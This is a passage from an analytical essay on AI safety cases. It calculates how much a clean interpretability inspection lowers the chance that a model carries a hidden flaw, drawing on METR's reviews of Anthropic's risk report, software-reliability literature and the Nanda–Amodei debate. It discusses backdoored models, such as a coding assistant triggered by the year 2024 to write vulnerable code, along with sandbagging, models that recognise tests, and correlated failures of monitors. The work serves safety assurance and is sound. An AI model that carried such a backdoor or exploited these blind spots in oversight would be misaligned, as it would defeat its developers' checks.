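The review most relevant to Claim 3 is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if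 there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In Claim 3, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues mostly rely on the models being unable to do catastrophic damage even if it does. Their argument doesn't require interpretability, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, and a developer would then need better evidence about what its models are trying to do.

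The review also had limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its claims but couldn't look for any mechanism that Anthropic's own inspection had missed. They also described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

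METR had much more access for its next review, which examined the August argument about automated research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and the private version of the report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings. Similar terms would suit a review of internal evidence, since a developer may have good reasons to keep details of a model's internals secret.

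### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines are for safety cases about training, so a developer has to argue about a model that is still changing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company had begun to use safety cases, and said that a model must now pass a review before it moves from research to staff use and then to release. The protections it described include training without live internet access and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds, both of which can work even if nobody understands the model.

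Internal evidence would be harder to use in a safety case for a model still in training than in one for a finished model. Circuits can move with further training, so a developer would have to repeat any inspection during the run. The developer would also have to avoid using the results to choose between runs.

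## How much confidence should a clean inspection add?

Suppose a developer inspects the coding assistant for a hidden mechanism that makes it write vulnerable code, and finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the mechanism was beforehand and how often the inspection would miss it if it were there. Henry is right that "a diagnostic that works three times out of four is better than none", but a safety case also has to show how much better it is.

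### From 5% to 1.3%

Let p be the chance, before the inspection, that the assistant has the flaw. Let d be the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of sound models in which the inspection reports a flaw. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

P(flaw | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that the model has a flaw and the inspection misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the model is sound and passes.

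Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a flaw, and the inspection has Henry's 75% detection rate and no false alarms. Of 10,000 such models, 500 have the flaw, and the inspection finds it in 375 of them and misses it in 125. All 9,500 sound models pass. So 125 of the 9,625 models that pass are flawed, or about 1.3%.

The calculation is quicker in odds. A clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is a quarter here, so odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 76. A second, independent inspection with the same detection rate lowers them to 1 to 304, or a chance of about 0.3%. But if the second inspection misses exactly the same flaws as the first, it passes the same 125 flawed models and the chance stays at 1.3%.

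False alarms hardly change the meaning of a clean result. If the inspection wrongly flagged 10% of sound models, the 1.3% would become 1.4%. False alarms matter much more when the inspection flags a model, because the chance that the model has the flaw would then be only 28%. People also learn to ignore a tool that is often wrong, as the auditors in the sandbagging game did with their probe. A flaw counts as missed if somebody dismisses the alarm, so developers need to measure the detection rate of the tool and its users together.

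### Working backwards from a target

Lowering the probability of a flaw from 5% to 0.1% means cutting the odds from 1:19 to 1:999. A clean inspection can do this only if it misses at most 19/999 of flaws, which requires a detection rate of about 98.1%. Measured rates are often far lower. Szablewski and colleagues' auditor identified 10.8% of the quirks they had mixed into a model's original training. At that rate, a clean result would lower the probability only from 5% to 4.5%.

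The developer also has to show that the inspection detects at least 98.1% of flaws. To claim this with 95% confidence, the developer has to plant at least 157 representative flaws and find all of them. An inspection with a detection rate of exactly 98.1% would find all of n planted flaws with probability 0.981ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 157. If the inspection misses one flaw, the developer needs to have planted at least 248 in total and found the rest.

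A less demanding calculation averages over the uncertainty about the detection rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for someone who starts with no idea how often a method succeeds and then sees it succeed n times out of n. That person should give the next attempt a probability of success of

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

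If an inspection finds all 51 planted flaws, its expected miss rate is 1/53, or 1.9%, which is just low enough to reach 0.1%. Someone who relies on this average accepts that the true detection rate may well be below 98.1% because it may also be higher. A regulator who wants protection against a lower detection rate should ask for 157 planted flaws instead.

Both numbers also depend on the starting chance of a flaw.

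| Chance of a flaw beforehand | After one clean inspection with a 75% detection rate | Detection rate needed to reach 0.1% | Planted flaws, all found, needed to show that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 99.9% | 2,992 |
| 20% | 5.9% | 99.6% | 747 |
| 5% | 1.3% | 98.1% | 157 |
| 1% | 0.25% | 90.1% | 29 |

Nobody can currently measure this starting chance. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would put it at 5% for a developer whose last 18 models were all sound. But they warn that such reasoning works only if the new product closely resembles the old ones, which they think is unlikely. The developer would also know only that nobody had found a flaw in the 18 models, not that they were sound, and those earlier checks may have used the same inspection.

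Developers can measure how often an inspection detects flaws they plant. They can also estimate its false-alarm rate, if the models they treat as sound really are sound. But no one can measure how often an inspection detects deliberate flaws that arise naturally, or how often two inspections would miss the same ones.

### What testing alone can show

Littlewood and Strigini were asking what a long run without failures shows about a program. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no useful opinion about it beforehand, they calculate that

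P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore gives an even chance of another thousand. An observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion. The standard in civil aviation is close to this, at fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years.

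An observer who already has a favourable opinion of the program needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program passes a test of 1,000 hours and the observer concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test.

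Finding and fixing bugs gets slower too, because the bugs that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

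In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long such testing would take. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure. Butler and Finelli add that testers can confirm such a low failure rate for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but runs quickly in tests, although few flight controls are like that.

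The coding assistant is easier to test. If reviewers caught every deliberate flaw, three million clean changes would show with 95% confidence that it writes fewer than one such flaw per million changes. The assistant makes three million changes in about four months. If reviewers caught only 21% of the flaws, as they did with the less familiar flaw in the 2021 review experiment, showing the same thing would take about 14 million clean changes, which would be expensive but possible to review.

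The difficulty is that test cases must be statistically like real use, a condition set by Littlewood and Strigini. A model that recognises tests breaks this condition, as does a trigger that depends on a future date. This is the best reason to want evidence from inside the model. For rarer and worse events, such as a catastrophe once in a billion sessions, the number of tests needed becomes an obstacle again.

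Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining evidence from tests, past products and development methods would help only modestly. They preferred to design the surroundings so that nobody had to rely on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the evidence. A regulator could cap the credit for inspecting a model in the same way, for example by never letting one clean inspection reduce the estimated odds of a flaw more than tenfold.

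### Inspections that fail together

Software engineers have long hoped to get high reliability by combining imperfect parts. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. The system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in a given hour if the versions fail independently, but the chance could be as high as one in 100 if they don't.

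Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions, written by programmers at two universities, on a million inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, call the individual versions extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli put the average failure rate at 0.07%, so if failures were independent, two typical versions would fail together on about one input in two million. Joint failures were much more common than independence predicts, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

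An experiment like this can refute independence but can't establish it for very reliable systems. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if the versions were independent, joint failures should happen about once in ten billion hours. If they happened once in ten million hours instead, a century of testing would probably not reveal one. The engineers would conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

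Separately written versions of a program may fail on the same inputs because their programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe another cause, which affects even teams with nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

Flaws in models probably also vary in how hard they are to find. If m is the average miss rate and v is its variance from one flaw to another, two inspections with the same strengths both miss a flaw with probability

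m² + v

Suppose 80% of possible flaws are easy, with a 90% chance of being found, and 20% are hard, with a 15% chance. The overall detection rate is still 75%, but v is 0.09, so both inspections miss about 15% of flaws instead of 6%. Two clean results then leave a 0.8% chance of a flaw, not 0.3%. (The same variation makes capture-recapture estimates too low.)

A second inspection with a lower detection rate can therefore be the better choice. The table is based on the same 5% chance of a flaw and the same first inspection, and on the assumption that the two inspections miss flaws independently within each group of flaws.

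| Second inspection | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Found overall | Chance of a flaw after two clean results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as the first | 90% | 15% | 75% | 0.8% |
| Different strengths | 70% | 95% | 75% | 0.17% |
| Weaker overall, but good at hard flaws | 30% | 80% | 40% | 0.47% |

The weaker tool finds just over half as many flaws as the first, but adding it increases confidence more than adding another tool of the first kind would.

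Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing multiple versions of a program, because language models can do it cheaply. AI auditors are also cheap to copy, but a hundred copies of one model could all miss a flaw that a single auditor of a different kind would notice.

### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers call a line of argument that supports a claim by itself a "leg", and they often want two. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much confidence the second leg adds. The claim they considered was that a safety system fails less than once per 1,000 times it has to act. One leg was a set of tests without a failure, and the other was a formal check of the program against its specification.

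In one example, each leg alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. Had the legs been independent, the doubt would have been 1.4%, the product of the two. The combined doubt is higher because the legs rest on assumptions that can fail together. The check depends on a correct specification, and the tests depend on a correct oracle, the person or program that judges whether each result is right. Someone who misunderstands what the system should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

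In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong at the start, and the system then passes 4,602 tests and the formal check. With the same test results, the remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is wrong in exactly those cases.

Passing tests can even reduce confidence in a system. Littlewood and Wright found an extreme case in which an observer is 99.6% confident in a system, sees it pass 17,921 tests, and ends up 67% confident. The results are so good that the observer starts to suspect the oracle used to judge the tests, and the probability that it is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. They don't say whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce this result. Rushby, in *Hugin Intro*, notes that such paradoxes disappear if one leg of the argument is an idealised verification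 that would show the system to be perfect, but inspection of a large model falls far short of that.

An interpretability tool that finds no flaws in one model after another could be broken. Developers can check for this by occasionally giving the inspectors a model with a planted flaw, without telling them which one it is.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a simpler way to combine legs. If one leg gives 95% confidence, the other gives 90%, and they are independent, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the stronger leg already covers everything the weaker one does, the combined confidence is just 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the combined confidence by their confidence that the legs are diverse and independent. If that is 90%, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%, which is less than the stronger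 leg gave alone.

That last step seems too harsh, because the stronger leg still provides 95% even if the legs overlap completely. Putting 90% weight on independence and 10% on complete overlap gives about 99%. Still, a developer who can't defend independence should claim only 95%.

### When internal evidence is a useful second leg

Behavioural tests and internal inspection often share an assumption about inputs, so these two legs are less different than they look. If researchers read the assistant's internal activity during the behavioural tests, and no prompt gives the year as 2024, the mechanism may stay inactive throughout, and both legs would then miss it. The legs are more diverse if the inspectors choose their own prompts, work from the weights, or compare the model with an earlier version.

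The confidence added by a clean inspection depends on how often the internal tool detects flaws that the behavioural tests miss. To measure this, a developer can plant flaws, set aside those that the tests catch, and count how many of the rest the tool finds. If clean tests have already lowered the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1.3%, the tool has to find 92.4% of the remaining flaws for a clean inspection to lower it to 0.1%. To show that detection rate with 95% confidence, the tool has to find all of 38 planted flaws that passed the tests. When the tests catch three quarters of planted flaws, the developer has to plant about 150 to get those 38. That is almost as many as the 157 needed for an inspection alone, so combining it with tests barely reduces the number of flaws the developer has to plant.

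Today's tools may find far fewer of the flaws that the tests missed. A tool that found 30% of them would lower the 1.3% to 0.9%. This reduction is useful if the tool is cheap, but 0.9% is still too high for a safety case that needs 0.1%.

Internal evidence can also fix a weakness in the behavioural leg of a safety case instead of adding a separate leg. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes a steering test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that, in Littlewood and Wright's terms, checked the oracle. If a model still behaves well under such steering, the behavioural tests deserve more weight, but only to the extent that the steering works.

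### Nanda, Amodei and many imperfect layers

Neel Nanda's remark that failing to find misalignment "tells us little" follows from Bayes' rule when the detection rate is low. A tool that misses most flaws can still be good at demonstrating a problem, even if it is nearly useless for ruling one out. If a model has a 5% chance of being flawed, and a tool finds 20% of flaws and wrongly flags 1% of sound models, an alarm raises the chance of a flaw to 51%, while a clean result lowers it only to 4.1%.

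*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) gives several reasons to expect low or unknown detection rates. Tools miss things, and researchers have no correct answer to compare their explanations with. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms, and a capable model might learn to make its computation hard to read. Researchers would also have to know how much of a model they need to understand to show that it has no mechanism for deception, and Nanda asks whether that is 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

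One reader replied that 99.9% would be enough, because people could run the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another answered that existing explanations covered closer to 20–50% of the small parts of models they described. Nanda doubted that current methods measure understanding strictly enough, since a reconstruction can include things nobody has understood, but was more concerned about whether anyone could reach 99.9% at all. Running only the understood part would also change the task from inspecting the developer's model to building a replacement good enough to use.

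Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one. Nanda's post was partly a response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet strongly that it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose advanced AI within five to ten years. He wants to look inside models because a deceptive model's behaviour can't be trusted to show whether it is deceptive, so asking it about its intentions is like asking people whether they are terrorists.

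The argument about behaviour is sound, but it doesn't show that internal tools will work. Nanda calls the reasoning an isolated demand for rigour, because interpretability doesn't meet the standard applied to behavioural tests either. With 2027 a few weeks away, the auditing games don't suggest that interpretability reliably detects most problems. Detecting most problems would also be too modest a goal for many safety cases. If a scan detected 51% of flaws, a clean result would lower a 5% probability of a flaw only to about 2.5%. If it detected 90%, the probability would fall to about 0.5%.

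One reader's reply to Nanda supports Amodei. The reader argued that companies train their models hard to seem friendly, while most models in research experiments have had much less of this training. Questioning may therefore work better in those experiments than on a commercial model, whose internal activity could reveal more than its answers. Nanda agreed in principle. If the reader is right, the games understate what internal tools would add in practice, but nobody has measured by how much.

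Amodei and Nanda disagree less about what to do next. Amodei wants to combine scans with other ways of training and aligning models. Nanda recommends layers of defence that each miss some problems, and told 80,000 Hours that developers need a portfolio of methods. In the excerpt *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but doesn't expect anything else to guarantee it either. Nanda takes high reliability to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If this depended on a single inspection, the inspection would have to find every one of almost 3,000 planted flaws to demonstrate that reliability.

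The case for layers is strong, but how the developer connects them matters. Nanda suggests starting with a probe that takes little compute and running a more demanding check, such as an AI that reads the model's reasoning, only when the probe flags something. If the probe catches 90% of flaws and the second check confirms 80% of those, the pair catches 72%, fewer than either might catch alone. This arrangement saves compute and removes false alarms, but it can't find flaws the probe missed unless the second check also examines some of the cases in which the probe found nothing.
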